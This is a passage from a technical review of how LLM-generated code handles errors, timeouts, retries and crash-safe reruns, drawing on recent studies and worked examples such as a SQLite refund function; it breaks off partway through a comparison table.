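Two other CWE entries cover handlers that exist but are badly written. CWE-390 covers code that detects an error and takes no action, like the third function above. CWE-396 covers generic catches, where a single handler catches every kind of exception. A generic catch around the paging call would treat a misspelled variable name as a network failure, which can hide the real fault for a long time.

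Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, looked for weaknesses in published code. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for files with comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "with GitHub Copilot". They ran CodeQL on about 7,700 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. About 12% of the files they could analyse had at least one weakness on the CWE list.

Both kinds of bad handler were among the five most common weaknesses in both ChatGPT's and Copilot's Python files. In Copilot's Python, CWE-390 made up 27 of the 238 findings (11.3%) and CWE-396 made up 24 (10.1%). More than half of the findings were unused variables, which are usually harmless.

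Like the CWE-20 figures, these are shares of findings, not of files. Copilot had 175 Python files, so at most about one in six had a CWE-390 finding, even if each finding came from a different file. The share of files that swallow errors could be higher, because a scanner that looks for handlers with no action may miss those that only log the error. In the study of catastrophic failures in distributed systems, handlers that only logged the error did the same damage as empty ones.

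It's also uncertain who wrote the flagged lines. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything after the comment crediting ChatGPT as generated, but half of the first serious findings were more than 43 lines below it, so a person may well have written those lines. People who add such comments may also be less experienced than most. The study has no human-written files for comparison, unlike other research on CWE-390 and CWE-248 (uncaught exceptions).

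A generic catch isn't always a mistake, either. For a gas leak, a handler that phones the control room after any error is arguably the safest choice, because a false alarm does little harm. CWE-390 is the more worrying of the two labels because the failure leaves no trace.

### Writing handlers on request

Two studies from 2026 removed the question of whether a model remembers to deal with errors. They made it the task.

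*CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write the missing exception handler for pieces of Java code from Android apps. For 100 of these pieces, the projects had tests that trigger the exception and check what happens next. When asked directly, with no information about the rest of the project, GPT-4o wrote a handler that passed these tests in 13% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 10%. Both models are from 2024.

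The team's own tool, CatchAll, raised these rates to 29% and 26%. It adds three things to the prompt: a table of which library calls tend to raise which exceptions, a trace of the calls around the code, and a pattern drawn from 20 similar handlers in other projects. Removing the table did the most harm, lowering GPT-4o's pass rate from 29% to 9%.

In one case from the WordPress app, the code reads text from an editor that may not exist yet. Direct prompting produced a weak handler, a generic catch that only printed the error, while CatchAll's version fetched the text in a safer way. Tao and colleagues also tested the prompt chain from *From Misuse to Mastery* with the newer models. It passed only 9% of the tests because it always rethrows the exception instead of recovering from it.

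The 13% may understate how often GPT-4o wrote useful handlers. A test that expects a particular fallback will fail a handler that makes a different reasonable choice, and a few lines of code aren't enough to determine which one the project requires. On a larger set of 1,000 pieces of code, GPT-4o named exactly the same exception as the original developer 39.2% of the time when asked directly and 53.6% with CatchAll. This measure is also strict, because it counts a broader exception as wrong even if it would have caught the error.

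Models did far better when the prompt specified the expected error behavior. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), Zhong, Zhang and colleagues studied the part of error handling that detects a problem and raises an exception. They removed this code from 304 Java methods in 75 projects and asked models to restore it. Each prompt included the developers' tests, which show which inputs should fail and with which exception.

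OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, passed all of the developers' tests on 82.7% of its first attempts. The researchers' tool, EXCODER, raised this to 95.0% by adding facts about the project, such as which methods are available and which lines run during the test. The rate with EXCODER fell to 77.3% when the researchers added automatically generated tests.

The drop suggests that some of the new checks fitted the examples but missed the developer's intention. A manual review of an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, found the same problem. About a quarter of its passing solutions behaved differently from the original, and most of these were too lenient. For example, in a library for the blogging site Tumblr, a video post can have an embed code or a file, but not both. The original method rejects a file if the embed code has been set, even if it is empty. The generated version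 allows the file when the embed code is empty, but it passed because the only relevant test set the embed code to "something".

The gap between 13% and 82.7% can't be attributed to the instructions alone, because the second model is newer and the tasks differ. But it is consistent with the 2023 prompt experiment, where success depended on telling the model which error to expect and when. Neither 2026 study measures how often a model leaves out error handling when the prompt doesn't mention it.

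### When the caller should handle the error

Like a missing retry, a missing exception handler is not always a defect. For example, the function that pages the person on call may not have access to the rota, while the code that calls it may. The function should then let the exception pass to its caller, and adding a try/except block would make the program worse.

The studies are inconsistent about code that leaves an exception to its caller. Ren and colleagues counted a method as incomplete if it let the Vector's own exception reach the caller, but as good practice if it checked the position and threw the same exception itself. The caller has to handle the exception either way. In RobustAPI, the code is a short answer to a question, so there is no caller to inspect. A Java method can declare that it may throw an exception, which formally makes the caller responsible for handling it, but a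 rule that requires a try/catch block would presumably count such a method as misuse. Some of the missing handlers counted in both studies must be harmless in this way, but the published figures don't show how many.

To settle this for a real program, someone has to follow the exception upwards until some code catches it, which can take a lot of reading. In the Android projects that Tao and colleagues collected, the trace of calls around a handler was on average 7.2 levels deep and spread over 5.7 files. If no handler turns up by the top of the program, whether that is a defect depends on how the program runs. A person who starts a script by hand will see the error and can try again, but the landlord's service runs unattended at night, so the missing handler is a defect there.

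Tao and colleagues argue for catching exceptions early, close to where they occur, because the program can recover at once and the logic stays in one place. That works when the code can do something sensible there, as in the WordPress case. When it can't, catching early encourages writing `pass`, which swallows the exception. A function with no handler still lets its caller decide what to do, but a swallowed exception or an ignored return value in C prevents that, because the caller gets no sign that the page failed.

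## How often does it wait without limit or fail to retry?

Researchers know much less about timeouts and retries than about input checks and exception handling. Nobody appears to have published what share of network calls, files or programs in generated code lack a timeout or a needed retry. Several teams have run scanners with a missing-timeout rule on generated code, but reported only totals or the most common warnings. The available prevalence figures come from open-source projects and don't separate human-written code from model-written code.

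### What the scanners found

Bandit, a security scanner for Python, has a medium-severity rule called B113 that, much like Pylint's W3101, flags calls made through the Requests library without a timeout. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, ran Bandit on 250 programs that five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote from plain prompts. Bandit reported 53 issues of medium or high severity. Dhuri doesn't break these down by rule, but B113 could have flagged at most 53 of the programs (21%).

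The true share is probably far lower. When Dhuri added 267 words of requirements before the same tasks, Bandit reported 11 issues instead of 53. The requirements covered money, time zones, passwords and similar matters but not timeouts, so most of the original issues probably weren't missing timeouts. But few of the tasks seem to need a call to another server, and without one there is no timeout to leave out. Typical tasks are to work out a partial refund, check a login or schedule a meeting.

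Older results don't rule out a higher rate. In *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 470 tasks from Stack Overflow, about 31% of which involved networks. One of the two most common weaknesses in the resulting programs was CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption. Bandit classifies missing timeouts as CWE-400, so they may account for many of these findings, but the paper doesn't count them separately. Bandit flagged 40.2% of GPT-4's programs for weaknesses of any kind, so that is the most it could have flagged for missing timeouts. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) ran both Bandit and Pylint on generated answers to the same set of tasks, so the data needed to calculate the rate of missing timeouts probably exist.

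Scans of real projects also don't report how often timeouts are missing. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) whose GitHub records credit an AI coding assistant. It ran Pylint, Semgrep and a JavaScript checker on the code before and after each commit and found 484,366 new issues, but it lists only the most frequent rules. The fifth most frequent in Python fired 17,376 times, so missing-timeout warnings must number fewer than that, but this limit is too loose to be useful. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) ran Pylint on 4,762 pull requests from coding agents, and the warnings it reports are for long lines and duplicated code.

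Liu and colleagues describe one missing timeout. In December 2024, the coding agent Devin added a `requests.get` call with no timeout to a web-search tool. The call was still in the project's latest version when the researchers checked more than a year later.

### Three audited projects

A few more cases appear in *Missing Network Timeout*, an entry in an online catalogue of faults in AI-written code. MiniMax-MCP, a server that gives AI agents access to voice and video tools, had six calls with no timeout in one file. Cogtrix, an agent program, ran GitHub's command-line tool in four places with no time limit, although two of its other files did set limits. A command-line tool from the Dagster project still had three calls with no timeout after an earlier fix added timeouts elsewhere.

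These cases show that the fault reaches software in real use, but they don't show how often, because the catalogue's author chose them for having the fault. The author also inferred some of the AI authorship from clues such as contributors' names. The same entry lists about 25 unprotected calls in Open Library, but people may well have written most of them, since the codebase is about a decade old.

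The author blames tutorials, which usually leave out the timeout to keep an example short. A model would therefore have been trained on far more calls without a timeout than with one. The right limit also depends on the service being called, which the model may have no information about. Both explanations are plausible, but the entry includes no test of either.

### How one missing timeout stops a service

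Suppose eight workers, each handling one request at a time, run the landlord's repair service. Each request looks up the tenant's address on another server. Two requests arrive each second and 1% of the lookups hang, which gives 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 hangs a second, or one every 50 seconds. With no timeout, each hang blocks a worker permanently, so on average all eight are blocked after 8 × 50 = 400 seconds, or under seven minutes.

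Until then the service looks healthy, because 99% of the lookups succeed and the remaining workers handle the load. If an ordinary request takes less than half a second, even the last worker can keep up. Once that worker is stuck too, the service stops responding. A tenant who then reports a gas leak gets no response, even though the paging server is working and the code that calls it may be correct.

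A timeout frees each stuck worker, so the average number stuck at any moment is the rate of hangs multiplied by the length of the timeout.

| Timeout | When 1% of lookups hang | When every lookup hangs |
|---|---|---|
| None | All eight workers stuck after about 400 seconds | All eight stuck within four seconds |
| 60 seconds | 1.2 workers stuck on average | Service would need 120 workers |
| 5 seconds | 0.1 | 10 |
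| 1 second | 0.02 | 2 |

When hangs are rare, even a one-minute timeout keeps the service running. In a full outage of the lookup server, a five-second timeout is too long, because eight workers can clear only 1.6 requests a second and the queue grows. A scanner that only checks whether a timeout exists would therefore pass some code that still fails. Users whose requests reach a worker during the outage at least see an error and can phone instead. As Tip points out, a quick failure usually helps a caller more than an endless wait.

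### Unbounded calls to language models

Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) give the closest thing to a prevalence figure, for programs that call a language model over the network. Their paper, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, describes a fault called "unbounded max metrics", in which the programmer sets no limit on the wait, the number of retries or the length of the reply. Their static checker found it in 76 of 200 open-source Python systems (38%). They checked 22 of its findings by hand, and 19 were correct.

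The 38% covers three settings, not just timeouts, so a flagged program may have a timeout and lack only a limit on the reply. The figure may also be too low, because the checker may have missed cases and the team did not estimate how many. A follow-up, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), tested a later version of the checker that looks for nine kinds of fault. That version found 71.8% of the cases in a hand-checked sample, counting all nine kinds together.

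The figure also isn't specific to generated code. The follow-up describes the faults as ones in human-written code, but some of the code probably came from models. The 2025 team chose half of its 200 projects by keyword, popularity and recent updates and took the rest from an earlier dataset, apparently without checking whether people or models had written them.

Library defaults also complicate such counts. In *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, Klymenko (2026) tested two popular Java frameworks for calling language models, using a stand-in server that simulated faults on demand. When the server never replied, an ordinary Spring AI call with default settings made four 60-second attempts and failed after 243 seconds. LangChain4j made three attempts and failed after 181 seconds. A checker that looked only for an explicit timeout would flag both programs, though neither waits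 forever. Even so, three or four minutes is a long wait for an urgent task such as handling a gas leak.

Confirmed hangs look much rarer than missing settings. *AegisAsync* (2026) presents a tool that looks for six kinds of fault in asynchronous Python programs, which handle many waiting tasks at once. The paper reports 457 confirmed bugs in existing packages. Eight were missing timeouts, seven of which were reproduced in a running program, while 241 came from starting too many tasks at once. The eight are a share of bugs, not of network calls, so they don't measure how often programmers forget a timeout. Asynchronous libraries often set a timeout by default, as HTTPX does, which may partly explain the low count.

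### Too few retries and too many

No study appears to count how often generated code retries too little or too much, so the evidence comes from existing systems.

In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) read 70 reports of retry bugs in eight large open-source Java applications. Developers had accepted all 70 as real bugs.

| What was wrong | Bugs |
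|---|---|
| No retry code, or retries switched off | 8 |
| Program did not retry a temporary error | 8 |
| Program retried a permanent error | 9 |
| No delay between attempts | 10 |
| Faulty limit on the number of attempts | 13 |
| Faults in how the program repeated the work, such as leftover data | 22 |

About 32 of the 70 bugs involved too much retrying and 16 involved too little, although a few of the 13 faulty limits stopped the attempts too early. The real balance may be different because the researchers searched bug reports for words such as "retry" and "reattempt", which are less likely to appear in a report about a program with no retry code. The last row covers damage from repeated runs, which can happen even when the number of attempts is right.

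The individual bugs show how hard it can be to decide whether to retry. Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, had 74 error codes, and its developers left one temporary error off the list of errors to retry. In HDFS, a file system for large clusters, one job gave up only when its number of attempts exactly equalled the configured maximum, so it retried forever if someone set the maximum to a negative number. A scanner that checked only whether the retry loop had a limit would have missed this bug.

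Retries also multiply across layers, as in Amazon's example of five services. If three layers of a program each make up to four attempts and the server at the end is down, a single request leads to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to that server. A model that writes one function at a time, without the other retry loops in its context, could easily add another.

Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, give a formula for the extra load. If each attempt fails with probability p and a layer allows n retries after the first attempt, the expected number of attempts is:

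1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ = (1 − pⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

With three retries and p = 0.5, the sum is 1.875. Raising it to the power of the number of layers gives an upper limit for the whole chain, about 6.6 for three layers. When every attempt fails, the sum is 4 and the limit is 4³ = 64.

The limit far exceeds the actual load if only the last server is faulty and it fails half its calls at random. The innermost layer then succeeds within four attempts about 94% of the time, so the outer layers rarely retry and the server receives roughly twice its normal load. Layered retries add the most load during a long outage, when every attempt fails.

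Mehan and Saluja also searched 200 popular Python projects built from cooperating services and detected retry code in 23 of them, with 113 separate retry settings in total. Of these settings, 35 (31%) retried with no delay, and only one added jitter. Of the 73 that set a number of attempts, 32 allowed more than five. One project supplied 23 of the 113 settings, so these figures partly reflect the habits of a few teams. The study did not record whether people or models wrote the code.

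Their simulation produced a more alarming result, but it is hard to interpret. Requests pass through a chain of five services, each with room for twice its normal load. When three of the services failed 60% of requests, 55.4% of requests succeeded without retries and 41.5% succeeded with three retries, backoff and jitter. Retries also lowered the success rate in two milder scenarios. Mehan and Saluja explain that retries compete with new requests for queue space, but the highest load they measured was only 1.34 times normal, which should have left plenty of room. The way nested retry loops multiply requests is a better reason for caution than this simulation.

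### Why absences are hard to count

Counts of missing code can be far too high. The search of 200 projects detected retry code in 11.5% of them. Mehan and Saluja then searched in full 30 of the 177 projects where it had found none, and 10 of the 30 did contain retry code. If the same proportion holds across all 177, the search missed about 59 projects, and the true share with retries is about 41%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 57%.

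Most of the missed code consisted of hand-written loops, which have no standard form. Stoica and colleagues had the same difficulty, as none of the code behind the 70 bugs they studied used a dedicated retry function, and about 45% of cases had no loop. For example, the program might put a failed job back in a queue and pick it up again later. The clearest signs of a retry were comments, log messages and variable names.

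Bandit's rule for missing timeouts raised false alarms soon after it came out, even though a missing timeout seems easier to spot because the word is either in the call or not. In *Bandit 1.7.5 false positive for request_without_timeout (B113)*, a discussion on PyCQA's issue tracker for Bandit, one developer reported a warning about code that already had a default timeout, set in another library. Another found that Bandit flagged a call containing `timeout=60 * 3` because it could not evaluate the multiplication and treated the value as absent. A commenter recalled that developers had worried about the rule's low confidence when they added it, and advised people to disable it if it raised too many false alarms. The problem extends beyond this rule, as two other scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, often disagree with experts about generated code, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure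 LLM Code Generation* (2026).

A text search for "timeout" could lead to the opposite mistake of counting unsafe code as safe. A programmer can write `session.timeout = 30`, expecting it to cover every call made through a Requests session, but *Missing Network Timeout* warns that Requests silently ignores this line. The search would find the word even though every call could still wait forever.

Even a working timeout may be the wrong length, because a slow server looks the same as a hung one until the first piece of its reply arrives. In one of Klymenko's tests, the server hung for five seconds and would have answered a second attempt. In another, it was working normally but took 8.5 seconds to begin its reply. With a three-second limit, the program recovered from the hang but stopped after three attempts without getting the slow reply. A ten-second limit let the slow reply through but would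 have made the program wait through the whole hang.

Klymenko injected faults and recorded attempts at the server instead of searching the code for them, which avoided most of the counting problems. The same method would work for generated programs. It would catch timeouts set inside libraries and retries written in any form, but only for the calls the program makes during the run.

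## Is generated code safe to run again after an interruption?

Generated code often isn't safe to run again after an interruption unless the prompt asks for it to be. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) had ten models write everyday backend code, such as functions that issue refunds or send invitations. They stopped each program just before each of its writes and then ran it again. With a plain prompt, 39% of the working programs left data half-updated after at least one of these stops. Of the database programs that passed every one of these tests, 54% passed only because of a default setting in Python's database library and failed when the researchers changed it.

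Jobs on a server are routinely interrupted because a new release restarts the server, or because the job runs out of memory or exceeds its time limit. An operator or a scheduler then runs the job again. The retries in the last section repeated a single network call, but a rerun starts the whole job over with anything the first run saved still there.

### One refund in two modes

Mahmud and colleagues begin with a refund function that an LLM wrote for an online shop. A function with the same flaw could look like this:

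```python
def refund_order(conn, order_id):
    customer_id, total, status = conn.execute(
        "SELECT customer_id, total, status FROM orders WHERE id = ?",
        (order_id,),
    ).fetchone()
    if status != "paid":
        return False
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + ? WHERE id = ?",
                 (total, customer_id))
    # the server restarts here
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = ?",
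                 (order_id,))
    conn.commit()
    return True
```

The calling code passes in `conn`, an open connection to a SQLite database. The order cost 50, its status is "paid" and the customer has no credit yet. The server restarts when execution reaches the comment, and an operator notices the failed job and runs it again.

The outcome depends on *transactions*, which are groups of database changes that take effect either completely or not at all. SQLite guarantees this even if the program crashes or the computer loses power partway through. A program opens a transaction with BEGIN and ends it with COMMIT, which saves the changes, or ROLLBACK, which discards them. Without a BEGIN, according to SQLite's *Transaction*, each statement is its own transaction, and SQLite saves the changes when the statement finishes. This is called autocommit mode.

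The refund function contains no BEGIN, but Python's SQLite library, `sqlite3`, adds one by default. According to its manual, the library opens a transaction before any INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or REPLACE statement if none is open. The calling code can turn this off by opening the connection with `isolation_level=None`, which leaves the database in autocommit mode.

| Step | Default mode | Autocommit mode |
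|---|---|---|
| First run adds 50 to the credit | Library opens a transaction, and the 50 is provisional | SQLite saves the 50 at once |
| Server restarts | SQLite discards the 50: credit 0, order "paid" | Credit 50, order still "paid" |
| Second run checks the status | "paid", so it continues | "paid", so it continues |
| Second run adds 50 | Credit 50, provisional | Credit 100, saved |
| Second run updates the order and commits | Credit 50, order "refunded" | Credit 100, order "refunded" |

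The customer gets one refund in the default mode and two in autocommit mode. The status check prevents a second refund if the first run finishes, but it fails after the interruption in autocommit mode because SQLite saves the credit before the status. If the two updates were swapped, the second run would find the order already "refunded" and stop, leaving the customer with no refund. The call to `commit()` doesn't help because it ends a transaction but never opens one.

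Two lines just before the first UPDATE would fix the function in both modes:

```python
    if not conn.in_transaction:
        conn.execute("BEGIN")
```

The condition is there because SQLite raises an error if a program tries to open a transaction inside another.

Both modes are common in practice. Django, a popular framework for building websites in Python, uses autocommit by default, according to *Database transactions*. Psycopg, a widely used library for PostgreSQL databases, opens a transaction before any database operation by default, according to *Transactions management*.

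### How the researchers staged the crashes

Mahmud and colleagues wrote 24 tasks. Eleven involve only a database, eight combine a database with something outside it, such as an email or a file, and five involve only files. Each plain prompt contains the first line of the function, the layout of the data and the business rule, but does not mention crashes.

The team ran six of the ten models on its own hardware. These "local" models all specialise in code and have 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They include three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and the newer Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2. The team used the other four, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-120b, through APIs. These "API" models are mostly larger and newer, and they reason before answering, so a gap between the two groups can't be traced to any one of these differences.

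Each model generated ten programs for each prompt, which gave 2,400 programs for the plain prompt. Three other wordings brought the total to 9,100. One of these wordings applied only to the 19 tasks with a database.

The researchers first ran each program normally and kept those that gave the right result. Their test software intercepted every database command, file change and email, and stopped the program just before each one. When these operations were in a loop, it did this at the first, middle and last repetition. Some stops raised an error that the program could catch, while others killed the program. The software then ran the program again with the same inputs and inspected the data. It repeated the procedure in the other transaction mode, for a total of 202,401 crash scenarios.

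Some programs used the clock to build keys that were meant to be unique, so a second run looked safe if it happened within the same second as the first but unsafe if it happened a second later. The researchers therefore gave every program a simulated clock and started the second run ten simulated minutes after the first.

They sorted the working programs into three classes:

- *Unsafe* programs left data half-updated after some crash in the default mode.
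- *Safe by accident* meant that a program passed in the default mode but left data half-updated in autocommit mode.
- *Safe by design* meant that it never left data half-updated in either mode.

Eight tasks include finishing interrupted work, such as resuming an import. For these, the researchers also rated a program unsafe if its second run failed or repeated work. For the other tasks, they counted repeated work separately, so a program rated safe could still repeat work.

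Two people judged 48 of the cases without seeing the software's verdicts and reached the same verdict in 43. The five disagreements were about how to apply the rules. In four of them, a crash had left behind a file that no database record pointed to.

### Safety that came from the library

With the plain prompt, 2,049 of the 2,400 programs worked. Of these, 1,092 were database programs that never left data half-updated after an interruption in the default mode. In autocommit mode, 54% of those 1,092 left data half-updated when interrupted (95% confidence interval 41% to 66%), though all of them gave the right result when nothing interrupted them.

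This is the strongest result in the study because it compares two runs of the same program, with the same task and crash points, that differ only in transaction mode. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, so the problem isn't confined to weak models.

The results for individual tasks vary a great deal. These are shares of the working programs, with all ten models combined:

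| Task | Unsafe | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Process pending jobs | 2% | 95% |
| Delete a user's data | 0% | 77% |
| Refund an order | 0% | 74% |
| Transfer money | 0% | 39% |
| Send queued emails | 24% | 0% |
| Invite a user by email | 64% | 0% |
| Store an uploaded file | 100% | 0% |

Testing only the refund task in the default mode would have found no unsafe code, but in autocommit mode about three quarters of the same programs could leave a refund half done.

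Most of the database programs (70%) had no transaction control. Of these, 42% were safe by accident and 37% were unsafe. Another 19% of the database programs opened their own transactions, and none of those was safe by accident.

The remaining 12% are the most likely to fool a reader, because they put their writes inside a `with conn:` block, which looks as if it opens a transaction. According to Python's manual, the block only commits or rolls back a transaction that something else has opened. This works in the default mode, where the first write inside the block opens one, but in autocommit mode there is no transaction and the block does nothing. Of the programs written this way, 73% were safe by accident.

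The library's default mode covers only four kinds of statement, which don't include changes to a table's layout. One task was to add a column for slugs (the short names used in web addresses) and fill it in. If the program crashes after adding the column, the column stays, and a second run that tries to add it again fails. On this task, 98% of the local models' working code was unsafe even in the default mode.

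### Emails and files

Rolling back a database transaction can't undo an email that has already been sent. In a typical failure, a program sends each queued email and then marks it as sent in the database. If it crashes between the two steps, it finds the email unmarked on the next run and sends it again. Marking the email first would avoid the duplicate, but a crash between the steps would then leave the email unsent for good.

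Django offers a partial remedy, `on_commit`, which delays an action such as sending an email until the database has saved the related changes. This stops a program from acting on a change that the database later discards, but the program can still crash after the save and before the action.

The better solution is a key, like the one on the gas-leak page. According to the prompts for the email tasks, the email service accepted such keys and dropped repeats, so one extra argument would have been enough, but many programs left it out. AI agents that call a service directly may do better. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) found that agents nearly always used keys when every write accepted one, which cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

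On the eight tasks with an effect outside the database, 60% of working programs were unsafe. On the five file tasks, 68% were. Only 1% of the programs that appended a line to a ledger were unsafe, compared with 79% of those that saved a user's setting and 91% of those that changed a configuration file. This is probably because opening an existing file to overwrite it empties it first, so a crash before the next write leaves the user with no settings. The usual precaution is to write a new file and then rename it over the old one.

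These differences are the main reason to be careful with the overall figure of 39%. On tasks that involve only a database, 8% of working programs were unsafe in the default mode. A test with more refunds and fewer file uploads would have produced a much lower overall rate. Mahmud and colleagues chose their tasks to cover common kinds of backend work, not to match how often programmers request each kind.

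| Share of working programs, plain prompt | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in the default mode | 50% | 26% |
| Repeats work on the second run | 33% | 18% |
| Fully crash-safe | 7% | 33% |

A program is "fully crash-safe" if it works in both modes and, after any crash in either mode, a second run finishes the job exactly once. This was true of 60% of Claude Sonnet 5's working programs and 2% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's.

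The results depended on the order of the writes and whether the program grouped them. Exception handling made almost no difference. Only five programs had different outcomes depending on whether the interruption raised a catchable error or killed the program. A program could therefore do well in the studies of exception handling described earlier and still refund a customer twice.

### What one added sentence changed

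Each of the other three versions of the prompt added one sentence. This table gives the share of working database programs that were unsafe in autocommit mode:

| Added to the prompt | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 54% |
| "This code will run in production." | 73% | 43% |
| A request that data stay consistent after a crash and that re-running be safe | 52% | 27% |
| A note that the connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |

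(The 54% in the first row has nothing to do with the earlier 54%, which was a share of the programs that had passed in the default mode.)

The API and local models differed most clearly in how they responded to the note about autocommit mode. The note helped the API models as much as the explicit request did, even though it didn't mention crashes. They seem to have inferred what the setting meant for the code. For the local models, the drop from 78% to 74% is small enough to be chance.

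The researchers also tried a note that named the default mode instead of autocommit, to check whether the note's content mattered. The local models did about equally badly with either note. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the only API models in this test, the default-mode note lowered the unsafe share by five or six points, and the autocommit note lowered it by a further 32 points. Those two models were evidently responding to what the note said.

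Asking for crash safety also helped in the default mode, where the unsafe share fell from 50% to 37% for the local models and from 26% to 6% for the API models. Repeated work fell from 18% to 0.3% for the API models, but only from 33% to 29% for the local models. The local models followed the part of the request about consistency better than the part about running the program again.

Their gain may also be smaller than it looks, because the share of their programs that worked dropped from 77% to 72%. If programs that don't work count as failures, the improvement shrinks to seven points, which could be due to chance. At less random settings, the request no longer helped two of the three local models that the team retested.

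Even when a model responded well to the explicit request, the safety of its code could depend on the library. With that request, only 2% of Gemma 4's working programs were unsafe in the default mode, but 51% of its database programs were unsafe in autocommit mode. Adding the note about the mode to the request reduced the latter figure to 2%. Gemma 4 could therefore write its own transactions, but apparently relied on the default unless the prompt ruled it out. For the local models, 52% of programs were unsafe with or without the added note.

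### Repairing unsafe programs

The researchers also asked all ten models to repair 265 unsafe programs that the local models had written from plain prompts. In every repair prompt, they told the model that the process could be killed at any point and that the code had proved unsafe in testing. Some prompts also included the findings of a simple static check, and others included a description of the crash that had caused the failure. The researchers counted a repair as successful only if it made the program fully crash-safe.

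The API models repaired between 85% and 98% of the programs at the first attempt, depending on the model and the feedback, and averaged between 95% and 99% after a second. The local models repaired between 1% and 52% at the first attempt, and the best of them reached 61% after two. Between 10% and 31% of the local models' first attempts broke the program completely, compared with 6% or less for the API models.

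The extra feedback made little difference, and the API models rarely needed to be told where the fault was. Compared with only telling the model that the code was unsafe, describing the failed crash test added 3.2 percentage points on average, and providing the static findings added 4.9.

These results suggest that strong models can often write crash-safe code but don't do so by default. The API models fixed nearly all of the unsafe code when told about the problem, yet only a third of their own working programs were fully crash-safe with a plain prompt. Similarly, ChatGPT's Java programs in 2023 handled exceptions well only when the prompt named the exceptions.

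The experiment does not show why the models leave out the safe version. They may overlook crashes unless the prompt brings them up, or they may treat a short request as calling for short code. The sentence about production gives some support to the second explanation. It raised the stakes without naming any danger, and the API models' unsafe share in the default mode still fell by nine points. That effect is much smaller than the 21-point drop from asking outright.

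Recognizing that a program is unsafe may be harder than fixing it. On the same tasks, the API models produced fully crash-safe code 87% to 97% of the time when repairing a program and 59% to 81% when writing one from the explicit request. But a programmer who has no reason to suspect a fault would not ask for a repair. Running every program through a repair step could break some that were already safe, a risk Mahmud and colleagues did not test.

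Each program in the study was also written in a single response, without tools or a chance to run tests. A coding agent might catch some of these faults by testing its work, although a test in the default mode would miss every program that is safe by accident. Agents can also do harm when they try to recover from code that failed partway. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) estimate in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* that 24.6% of the recoveries they confirmed as following a partly completed block of code were harmful, for example because the agent placed the same order twice.

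### Is it a mistake to rely on the default?

Code that relies on HTTPX's default timeout does have a timeout, so it would be unfair to call it missing. One could defend the refund function in the same way. Python's manual documents the default mode, the prompt doesn't mention any other mode, and the function works as intended in the default one.

Mahmud and colleagues reply that the function doesn't set the mode. A programmer who chooses HTTPX gets its timeout, whereas the refund function receives its connection from other code and can't rely on it being in a particular mode. They add that a function that calls `commit()` already controls where the transaction ends, so it should also control where it begins. But they don't blame the models for failing with the plain prompt, which didn't specify which code should manage the transaction.

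Their argument is convincing for code that people will reuse, but less so for a short script that opens its own connection a few lines earlier. The 54% is best understood as the share of apparently safe programs whose safety depends on a setting elsewhere. It doesn't measure how likely such a program is to fail in use, which also depends on how many callers choose autocommit and how often a crash falls between two writes. The 39% doesn't depend on callers choosing autocommit, because those programs failed with the default in place.

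Human programmers may rely on the default just as much. The study included no human-written programs. It didn't need them to show that the safety came from the library, but without them we can't tell whether a programmer would have done better. The study also covers only one setting of one library in one language. The researchers expect their method to work for other defaults, but they don't expect the same percentages.

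The unsafe rates are probably too low for the tasks tested, because the software tried at most 40 crash points per program and didn't simulate power cuts.

In a future release, Python's SQLite library will by default keep a transaction open at all times unless the calling code asks for autocommit. Programs that are safe by accident today should stay safe, and the new default should also cover the slug column. A program that opens its own transaction with a bare BEGIN would stop with an error, because SQLite doesn't allow one transaction to begin inside another. The two-line fix to the refund function would still work because it checks for an open transaction first.

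## Is generated code worse in this respect than code people write?

The evidence doesn't support a general answer. Four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether generated code has more problems than human code, largely because the researchers selected and counted the code differently. A few narrower differences hold up, but they were found in code from older models.

CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, reported the worst result for AI in *Our new report* (2025). Pull requests written with AI averaged 10.83 issues, compared with 6.45 for those apparently written without it. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in GitHub projects, where the scanner CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code.

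*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 human-written functions in Python and Java with versions that three models wrote from the same descriptions. Whether the generated code was worse in this respect depended on the model. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extended the comparison to C and added a benchmark of difficult tasks.

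| Comparison | Sample | How the researchers identified AI code | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 320 AI-assisted and 150 human pull requests | Signs such as commit messages and files left by coding agents | Issues per pull request |
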